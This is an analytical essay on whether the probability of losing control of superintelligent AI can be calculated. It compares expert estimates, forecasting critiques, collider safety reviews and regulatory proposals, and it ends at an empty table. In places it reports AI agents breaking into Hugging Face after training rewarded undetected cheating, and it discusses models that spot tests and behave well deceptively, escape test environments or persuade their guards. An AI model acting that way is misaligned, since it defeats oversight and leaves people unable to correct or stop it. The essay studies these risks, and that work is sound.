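In September, he said in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that the probability of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if the world allowed "a completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots". That could mean 90% or 75%. Like his 2025 figure, this estimate is conditional on nobody restraining the race, but it also specifies a period.

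In an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, which InternetUA reported in October, Tegmark used the incident mainly to describe what AI agents are like. He said the agents had found one another, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and got into conflicts. He also imagined superintelligent robots that want to cover California with data centres. If residents tried to stop the robots from demolishing their homes, the robots might treat the residents as obstacles and justify further action as self-defence. In this scenario, h is high even though nobody built the robots to be hostile.

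The incident would not have given Tegmark much reason to raise an estimate of over 90%, since anyone with an estimate that high already expects AI systems to act against their overseers. Someone who had thought such behavior unlikely should have raised their estimate more.

### What other people's figures refer to

Other well-known estimates are mostly lower, but they refer to different events and conditions.

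| Person | Estimate | Event | Condition or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark, November 2025 | over 90% | humans lose control | no regulation |
| Max Tegmark, September 2026 | "way above 50%" | humans lose control | an unfettered race; the next few decades |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover | developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | none stated |
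| Dario Amodei, 2023 | 10–20% | loss of control, according to Engels and colleagues | none stated |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | the next decade |
| Dean Ball, November 2025 | about 0.01% | AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people | no additional regulation |
| Yann LeCun | negligible | loss of control, according to Engels and colleagues | none stated |

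Common Dreams reported that Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at 10–20%. This seems to conflict with the view that Engels and colleagues attribute to him, that loss of control is the default outcome. Both can be right if humans might survive under machine control. For example, a 60% chance of losing control and a 25% chance of extinction if that happened would give a 15% chance of extinction.

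Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, shows that the choice of event can change an estimate severalfold, even when the author and method stay the same. He estimated the risks of AGI by comparing it with earlier developments, such as the rise of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how he combined the comparisons, the average probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from about 0.03% to 4%. For AGI gaining control of the resources that humans control now, the average was between 16% and 26%.

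Amodei's figure is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues take their 10–20% from a 2023 interview, so it predates all the systems in their experiments. In the debate with Ball, Tegmark said that Amodei had spoken of a 15–25% risk, without saying what it was a risk of. If Amodei included harm from people misusing AI, his estimate for loss of control alone would be lower. He may also have assumed that companies and governments would take precautions, which could explain some of the gap between his number and Tegmark's.

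LeCun argued against Tegmark in a public debate on whether AI research threatens human existence. People can consider this risk negligible, as LeCun does, because they expect a superintelligence to be easy to control or because they don't expect anyone to build one. Only the first belief concerns the Compton constant, which is the probability of losing control if a superintelligence exists.

Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90% differ by a factor of 9,000, but Ball was estimating a takeover in which large numbers of people die. He found other bad outcomes much more plausible, including one in which a small group controls AI and most people have little power. He also argued that people who imagine new technologies tend to forget how society will adapt to them. He seems to expect all three probabilities in the product to be low, with companies noticing dangerous systems early and institutions changing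 in time to contain them.

Christiano's estimate is the easiest to compare with Tegmark's. He defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and "call[ing] the shots" on Earth as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. This definition is very close to Tegmark's idea of losing control. It doesn't require anyone to die, although Christiano thinks many people probably would.

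The conditions are also similar. Christiano's "coin flip" applies if developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can, and Tegmark's 90% applies if nobody regulates them. Christiano hopes the real probability is much lower because developers won't take the fastest route, but he considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies. He sees a high risk of a takeover within three years, whereas Tegmark was talking to CBS News about the next few decades.

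Christiano and Tegmark therefore seem to disagree about the risk, though they agree more about what an unrestrained race would involve. Christiano puts the chance that such a race ends in a takeover at about 50%, and Tegmark puts it at 90% or more. Christiano calls any such number a subjective opinion and says there is no quantitative model to derive it from. Tegmark cites a model, but it covers only f and its results range from 48% to 91%, so it can't settle whose estimate is closer to the truth.

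## Whether such a probability can be calculated for AI

The physicists at Los Alamos had never measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, but they knew enough physics to choose a value that was almost certainly too high. They also knew how quickly hot electrons radiate energy away. Nobody knows anything comparable about superintelligence. No law limits how persuasive a machine can be, or determines how likely it is to turn against its makers. The lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to their four games only summarise how some models of early 2025 played, and a far more capable model could depart from them without breaking any law of nature.

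Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, treat asteroids as an exception among threats to humanity because scientists have the data to calculate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

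Nobody knows how the frequency of small AI incidents relates to the frequency of large ones. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing AI risk, considers a standard insurance model whose inputs are how often accidents happen and how much damage each one does. Suppose the damage averages one unit per accident. If the share of accidents worse than z units is e<sup>−z</sup>, about 1 accident in 22,000 exceeds ten units. If the share is 1/(1 + z)<sup>2</sup>, the average is the same, but about 1 in 120 exceeds ten units. A dozen minor incidents would hardly help anyone decide which formula was right.

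### Whether ignorance is a reason to stop

The usual reply is that if developers can't calculate the risk, they shouldn't proceed. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, and Häggström thinks this obliges the developer to show even more restraint than the driver should.

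But not knowing a probability doesn't by itself make a gamble worse. If your estimate of the jump's risk averages out at 1%, the jump is as dangerous for you as one with a known risk of 1%. Not knowing the risk does give you a better reason to wait, because somebody could inspect the bridge first.

The argument that we must stop because we can't calculate the risk assumes a rule that nobody may do something potentially catastrophic until they have shown that the risk is small enough. This rule would forbid everything if it applied to every imaginable disaster. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider the objection that nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause the disaster. AI is different because researchers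 can describe how a superintelligence might escape control. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

The rule also assumes that waiting is fairly safe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström discusses, would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI because other dangers also threaten humanity and AI might help to avert them. Suppose that building a superintelligence now carries an unknown risk between 1% and 50%, while waiting twenty years for better safety research carries a 1% risk from other disasters. Waiting is at least as good anywhere in that range, so the decision doesn't require a more precise figure. But if one company waits and a rival builds the system instead, the rival's risk is equally unknown, so the company can no longer assume that waiting is the better choice.

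The reply is therefore much stronger as an argument for rules that bind every developer than as advice to one company. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses it this way, arguing that states have an international obligation to regulate AI even though the exact nature of the risk is undetermined.

Häggström also compares the Los Alamos report, which ended with a call for further work, to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The GPT-4 report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and it also called for further research, but OpenAI released the model anyway. The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists, who had calculated that igniting the air would take a vastly larger bomb than Trinity.

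### A risk that depends on people's choices

Atmospheric ignition would have been a single event, but loss of control could take years, and there may be no moment at which it clearly happens. Loss of control is therefore harder to define, though a developer could choose a practical test, such as whether its staff could still shut down every copy of the system within a day. Economists similarly use an agreed rule to date recessions, which are also gradual.

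People's choices are harder to account for. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the phrase "probability of doom" badly misleading, because humanity can make choices that lead almost inevitably to disaster or choices that make it extremely unlikely. He became frustrated when people at AI companies used the phrase as if their own decisions had no effect on the outcome.

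A reader commenting under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a related point. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but there is no such baseline for AI. Making a system do what people want is part of making a good product, so any real company does some work on safety.

Developers can avoid this problem by calculating a separate probability for each policy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) borrows an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. The figures are illustrative, and the paper also uses 25% as the full-speed risk. But a government choosing between the policies would mainly want to know the difference between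 the two probabilities, which would be useful even if both were somewhat too high.

A developer would also have to predict its own behaviour. It might promise to stop training at the first sign of deception by the model, then be tempted to continue because a rival is only a month behind. If the developer listed the promises its estimate depends on, outsiders would at least know that the estimate no longer applied once the developer broke one.

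### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a theory or personal judgment, and that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Insurers predict accidents from the records of similar drivers. For AI, people have suggested learning from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They also find no adequate theory for calculating the probability, because the outcome depends on technological progress and politics.

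The remaining method is judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants estimated the risk of extinction and tried to persuade each other over several months. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, but a quarter gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Forecasters with strong records on other questions had a median of 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

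Even people who are worried about AI can't always explain each other's figures. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, told PC Gamer that he knew only that the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% figure was Acemoglu's best guess, not where it came from (*The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*).

A good record on other questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. A record of predicting elections therefore can't show whether someone's 1% should have been one in a million. This problem is less relevant to the disagreement between Tegmark's 90% and Christiano's 50%. The difficulty there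 is that an unrestrained race to superintelligence would happen at most once.

Their argument only partly applies to the Compton constant. They discuss the probability of extinction within a given period, so forecasters must also guess whether anyone will build superintelligence, which the Compton constant assumes. They also accept that forecasts may be useful to companies, and object only to using them for public policy. But Tegmark hopes the companies' figures will lead to international rules, which is the kind of use they oppose.

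Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object that nobody has justified the particular probabilities given for AI risk. Some replies miss this point. Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let others track who has been right about AI progress. They do, but being right about progress is weak evidence that someone can predict a loss of control.

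Price replies more convincingly that when a choice is unavoidable, decision-makers often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, but two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so their rough estimate was much closer to the actual rate than the official target was. However, the engineers knew the rockets well, while nobody has worked with a superintelligence.

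The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor say people who want to restrict AI must justify their estimates to those whose freedom they would limit. Price says people who want to set aside a possible catastrophe must show that it is extremely improbable. Governments use both principles. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while software companies can usually sell a program without approval. Tegmark thinks superintelligence should be treated like medicine, but a calculation can't settle whether it should be.

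Narayanan and Kapoor are also more confident about policy than their argument allows. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. But as another commenter under their essay points out, if nobody can estimate this risk reliably, it is hard to see how they know which policies would increase it.

### The Breakthrough Journal's doubts

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, is less about forecasting. Its two writers claim no expertise in AI, but they have spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe. They have learned to ask how a disaster would happen and what assumptions lie behind a precise-looking figure. They think the debate focuses too much on extinction and too little on more plausible catastrophes, such as criminals or governments misusing AI.

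They see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in acted of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, and the agents applied what they had learned when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks in a poorly secured test. This explanation is reasonable, but it isn't very reassuring. A system can act against its overseers without having wishes of its own, and a developer could produce such a system by accidentally rewarding cheating during training.

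The essay also argues that the idea of misalignment is incoherent because people disagree about which human values an AI should follow. The Compton constant largely avoids this problem, because we don't need to agree on what people should want from a system to ask whether they can still correct it or switch it off.

### Two attempts to calculate the risk anyway

Freitas Groff tried to do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider hopeless, by collecting past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI. The table gives his estimates of the risk of extinction, or something comparable, over fifty years.

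| What he compared AI with | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a much cleverer species, which drives others extinct | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| consumer products with serious defects | almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| existing AI systems | 0% | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| known threats to humanity, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

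The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000, depending on the comparison. Even within one row, the estimate depends heavily on how he counted. No invention has caused human extinction, so he combined this record with a standard starting assumption (a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior). After n inventions without an extinction, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5/(n + 1). Counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%, while grouping them into seven categories gives 6.3%.

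Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side can answer one comparison with another. Freitas Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. The more weight someone gives to what humans have done to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates divided the path to disaster into six steps taken from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

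| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| people have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
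| this is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **all six multiplied together** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **overall risk when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Bates nevertheless gives 1.6% as his best estimate of the risk. He reasons that people disagree enormously about some of the steps, and a single very unlikely step makes the whole path unlikely. Suppose there are three steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 90% or 10%. In half of the possible combinations, at least two steps have a probability of 10%, and the overall risk is below 1%.

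But the ordinary average over all the combinations is still 12.5%, because the risk is 73% if all three steps are likely. Bates used a geometric mean, which is 2.7% in the example. It multiplies the values and takes a root, which gives much more weight to very small values. This may be a sensible way to combine different people's opinions. But someone who is personally unsure about all three steps, and has to decide once whether to go ahead, faces a 12.5% chance of disaster. In the discussion under the essay, Bates accepted that there was also a reasonable argument for the ordinary average.

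The choice of average explains much of the difference between low and high estimates. Changing the average lowers Bates's estimate from 18.7% to 1.6%, a factor of about 12. For the cleverer species in Freitas Groff's table, using the geometric mean lowers the figure from 6.7% to 0.5%, a factor of about 13.

The methods also start from different evidence. Freitas Groff began with records in which humanity has always survived, which tends to produce low estimates of extinction risk. Bates surveyed people interested enough in AI risk to answer his questions, and asked about permanent disempowerment, which humanity could survive.

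The result of multiplying the probabilities of steps still depends on personal judgment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same chain of conditions to several scenarios. One, associated with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, has inputs of 80% and 95% and gives a risk of about 70%. Another, associated with Yann LeCun, has inputs of 50% and 1% and gives a risk of less than 0.01%.

Still, dividing the problem into steps can show where people disagree, and therefore which step to study first to settle the disagreement. In Bates's survey, experts and other respondents gave similar answers except on whether AGI would go on to disempower humanity. If everyone had given the experts' answer to that question, the overall product would have risen from 18.7% to about 25%, closing more than half the gap.

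### When the calculation itself is wrong

Even if a company produced a calculation that experts accepted, it might contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a safety report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

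where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a report calculates a risk of three in a million, the figure that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% risk of disaster if it is. The overall probability is

0.000003 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000013

or about 13 in a million. The possible flaw adds 10 in a million, more than three times the calculated risk. Even if the report had calculated a risk of zero, the overall risk would still be 10 in a million.

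A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, even though mistakes can kill.

A calculation can be wrong because of a mistake in the arithmetic, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, when the true age is about 4.5 billion, partly because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which also heats the planet. People calculating the risk from superintelligence should perhaps worry most about a theoretical mistake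 like Kelvin's, because they have so little theory to work with.

A well-known failure of a model is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos that the United States tested in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

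The Castle Bravo explosion was about two to four times as powerful as predicted. An error that large in the heating rate would have eliminated the lowest safety factor in the ignition report, 1.6, but not the much larger margin in the amount of air a bomb could heat. However, Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict the actual yield, not to exaggerate the danger.

### The safety reviews of particle colliders

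Particle colliders raised a similar fear of destroying the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and the Moon and stars have survived. One influential analysis concluded from this kind of evidence that the risk was below two in a billion per year of operation.

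Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider's safety case. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if such disasters were common. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence of safety. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. This was lower than the original analysis had suggested, but the collider had already been running for five years when they pointed out the flaw.

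The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took a different approach in 2008, when they considered whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could produce a dangerous black hole. They gave no probability, but combined three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and similar black holes created by cosmic rays would already have done harm if they were dangerous. If it survived and lost its charge, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or belong to a type that would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

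The Earth would be in danger only if all three arguments failed. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. A developer could make the case for an AI system's safety in the same way, but it would have to make sure that the arguments didn't all depend on the same assumption, such as that the system will behave after release as it does in tests.

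*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk. That is the risk only if the physics is right. A group of physicists is much more likely than that to have made a mistake, so we can learn almost nothing from the figure about how safe the collider is overall.

A possible flaw in the calculation matters most if an AI company announces a very low risk. Suppose the company calculates a one-in-a-million risk of losing control, but its methods are so new that there is a 10% chance the calculation is seriously flawed, and a 10% risk of losing control if it is. The overall risk is then about 1%, or 10,000 times the company's figure.

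Allowing for the chance that a calculation is wrong usually lowers a high figure rather than raises it. If someone calculates a 90% risk, but there is a 50% chance that the calculation is badly wrong, and they would otherwise estimate 20%, the overall risk is 55%. This is a good reason to think Tegmark's 90% is too high, but not to think the risk is small.

Ord and colleagues recommend that independent groups repeat a calculation, and that one team attack it while another defends it. They also suggest checking whether the same method correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. A developer's method for calculating the probability of losing control should, for example, also predict how often AI agents break out of their test environments. Outsiders could compare this prediction with what happened over the following year.

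### Whether developers need an estimate or an upper bound

Tegmark has asked companies both to calculate a percentage and to provide quantitative bounds on the risk. People need an upper bound to decide whether a system is safe enough to launch. Russell asks for such a bound in Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, saying he wants developers to show, before releasing a product, that the risk of losing control is below a strictly defined threshold.

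A quantity can sometimes be bounded even when it can't be estimated, as with the fusion rate of nitrogen. Similarly, a developer might calculate an upper bound on what any system in its AI's position could do, without having to predict the AI's goals. This could work for a model with modest capabilities on an isolated computer. It is much harder with a superintelligence, because nobody knows how much it could achieve by persuading its guards or finding flaws in its software.

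Testing could also, in principle, put an upper bound on the probability. If a system passes all of n independent tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. But Häggström argues that tests can't cover every situation a model will meet after release, and that a clever model may recognise a test and deliberately behave well. Testers can trust the results only if the model isn't deceiving them, which is one of the things they are trying to find out.

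Showing that a system isn't ready takes much weaker evidence than showing that it is. If the highest acceptable risk were 1 in 10,000, the decision would be the same whether the real risk was 90% or 9%. In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a researcher who models AI risk recommends setting such thresholds before calculating, since the number matters mainly for the decisions that depend on it. The estimates from Engels and colleagues' oversight experiments could therefore be off by a factor of ten and still give a regulator reason to refuse permission. A company seeking permission would need much better evidence, because its upper bound on the risk could be far too low if it had overlooked a way of losing control.

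## Who would calculate the number, how low it must be, and what would follow

Tegmark wants the AI companies to calculate the Compton constant themselves. He told The Guardian that if several of them agreed on a figure, their consensus would create the "political will" for global safety rules. The companies would first have to publish honest figures, and their agreement would have to reflect more than shared assumptions. Governments would then have to respond with rules that work across borders.

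### The companies' interest in a low figure

A company that announces a 30% chance of losing control of its next system can expect trouble from regulators, investors and its own staff, while one that announces 0.1% can probably carry on. A company could reach a low figure without falsifying anything, because the calculation involves so many judgments. It could take the lowest failure rate from Engels and colleagues, 48.3% in Debate, then estimate a 30% chance that its system turns against its overseers and a 20% chance that people can't reverse the failure. Multiplying the three gives a risk of 2.9%. Someone who started from the Wargames failure rate in the same paper and set the other two probabilities to 100% would report 90.6%.

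Some companies might prefer an alarming figure. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, mentions sceptics who think talk of an AI doomsday could lead to regulations that favour tech giants over smaller competitors. A market leader might welcome a high figure for the industry if its own were lower than everyone else's.

People inside the companies give high estimates, but they speak for themselves. In a social media post, Hubinger of Anthropic put the probability of human extinction at over 10%. Christiano gave his 50% estimate of an AI takeover in his own lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He sits on the committee that governs safety and security across OpenAI, but he was not speaking for the OpenAI Foundation or its board. An official figure that high would damage a company much more,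 because lawyers and regulators could treat it as an admission.

A company that published a high figure and was the only one to act on it might achieve little. If three companies each have an independent 30% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 66%. If one of them stops, everyone still faces a 51% risk from the other two, and the company that stopped has lost its business.

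Some AI companies already make pausing conditional on what their competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when approaching dangerous thresholds, with some citing their competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But they would stop only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms.

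Tegmark describes the companies as trapped. In the Corriere della Sera interview that Newsbomb reported, he compared the race to a Greek tragedy in which the companies' leaders don't trust one another. If he is right, the companies are unlikely to volunteer figures that would slow them down, but they might publish them if they all had to do so on the same day. An agreed level of risk could also determine what would trigger a pause, which the companies' proposals leave open.

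### Agreement without accuracy

The Compton constant depends on a company's own system and safeguards, so companies that calculate it honestly should get different figures, and a single consensus figure would be wrong for at least one of them. The companies could more sensibly agree on a method, or calculate the risk from the same hypothetical system and compare their answers. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 report by Tegmark, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and employees of companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a possible starting point. One of its three research priorities is to develop ways of measuring the impact of current and future AI systems.

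But people who use the same method also share its mistakes. If five companies all extended the straight lines that Engels and colleagues fitted, their figures might agree closely, but all five would be wrong if skill at deception levelled off or suddenly jumped.

Two groups can agree and both be wrong, as happened when physicists reviewed the safety of the Brookhaven collider. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent examined papers by two groups that had used the survival of the Moon and stars to put upper bounds on the risk. Both groups originally suggested, wrongly, that these bounds were enough to show that the collider was safe.

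One group found a risk of at most 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> over the collider's planned ten years, and concluded that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk equalled that bound in each ten-year period, there would be one expected catastrophe over the 500 million years, or about a 63% chance of at least one. The other group wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, that group withdrew its reassurances and declined to say what risk was acceptable.

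Kent understood that by then the American government had already approved the experiments, partly on the basis of the original paper. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version. The theoretical arguments for the collider's safety were much stronger than these bounds, and Kent accepted that the true risk might well be zero. Even so, a second group's agreement had not protected the public from a basic mistake about what the numbers meant.

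### From a consensus to global rules

Tegmark assumes that the companies' figures would be alarming. If they all arrived at 0.5%, many politicians would probably be relieved. In the precedent he cites as a model, the people building the atomic bomb did the calculation, and it helped them decide to go ahead. They were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but their example gives little reason to expect that a calculation would lead to restrictions.

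A high figure from the companies would be harder to dismiss than one from a campaigner. But some politicians already respond to warnings that contain no calculation. Common Dreams reported that after Alexandr Wang of Meta warned about superintelligence, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted.

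After the Hugging Face break-in, President Trump told reporters that he didn't want to restrict the companies and come second to China. According to TVW, he has signed executive orders to limit state regulation and chosen a voluntary partnership in which developers let American intelligence agencies screen models before release. A consensus among American companies wouldn't remove his worry about China unless the Chinese government acted on the danger too.

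Tegmark thinks it would. In his Democracy Now! interview, he said agreements with China would be quite easy once there was real political will. He pointed out that Leonid Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter made deals on nuclear weapons despite little trust in each other, because neither wanted a nuclear war.

Those deals limited things that each side could count, such as missile launchers, which satellites can photograph. But if a treaty capped the Compton constant at 1 in a million, each government would have to trust the other's calculation, including its estimate of how a secret system would behave. Governments could more easily agree to limit something inspectors can check, such as the number of chips in a data centre. They might decide they need such a treaty because of the companies' figures, but the treaty would probably not include those figures.

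According to Madhyamam Online's *AI guru Stuart Russell warns of a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster without regulation*, Russell said that some executives see a Chernobyl-scale disaster as possibly the best case, because it might finally push governments to regulate. This is a second-hand account of private views, but it suggests that these executives have little faith that a calculated probability would persuade governments to act.

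### Outside calculation and the burden of proof

Tegmark, Russell and Häggström all want developers to bear the burden of proof. Tegmark expects that companies would then put "a massive effort" into safety. Because every competitor would face the same rule, no company would fall behind by being the only one to calculate honestly.

The conflict of interest would remain, and might get worse, since a company could now get permission to sell its product by reporting a low figure. Drug companies have a similar incentive, so regulators examine their data instead of accepting their conclusions. A rule requiring approval before release would also not cover systems that a company uses only internally. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate such risks before it uses a system widely within the company.

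Kent proposed that experts with no stake in an experiment should help assess its risk, well before anyone wants to run it. The Institute similarly recommends an independent audit for Google DeepMind and externally enforceable limits for OpenAI. Finding enough qualified people would be hard, because many of those who understand the most advanced models work for the companies building them. Campaigners such as the Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, also have a stake. Sceptics would therefore have reason to distrust a high figure from Tegmark, as he does a low one from OpenAI.

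Publishing the method would help even if everyone involved had a stake in the result, because a reader who thinks a developer has been too optimistic about its chances of recovering from a failure could change that assumption and see how much the result moves. Engels and colleagues published their method. Developers couldn't publish everything, since a detailed description of their safeguards might help an attacker or the AI system itself. Auditors with confidential access would have to check the unpublished parts.

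Christiano also calls for more transparency, safety standards shared between companies, and international coordination. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later when it matters.

### How low the number must be

Engels and colleagues cite American risk limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors but set no limit for AI. Tegmark didn't set one in The Guardian either, and neither he nor the Institute seems to have done so since. The Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a ban until people can control the technology and the public supports developing it, but somebody would still have to decide how reliable that control must be.

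Russell gives the most precise limit. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), an Institute press release, he asked for proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". This is 10,000 times stricter than the limit that Engels and colleagues cite for reactor core damage, though core damage does not necessarily kill anyone. The figure is Russell's own, and he has separately urged policymakers to define acceptable levels of risk for different consequences.

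Compton's supposed limit of three in a million would be much looser. If the disaster killed everyone alive today, about 8.2 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be

0.000003 × 8,200,000,000 ≈ 25,000

The figure of 25,000 deaths is an average over many imagined repetitions, in almost all of which nobody dies. It would be lower for loss of control, because people might survive that.

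Kent argues that we should take this average seriously. A 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> risk of killing the six billion people then alive gives 120 expected deaths, and he considers that risk at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. He doubts that any government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

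Häggström takes a position between the two. He gives great weight to the expected loss, but won't condemn a one-in-a-million risk on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. On some estimates of how many people could live in the future, even a risk of 10<sup>−30</sup> means an expected loss of trillions of lives, which, taken literally, would make even crossing the street seem too dangerous.

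The table applies the same multiplication to four suggested limits.

| Source of the limit | Highest acceptable risk | Expected deaths if the disaster killed everyone |
|---|---|---|
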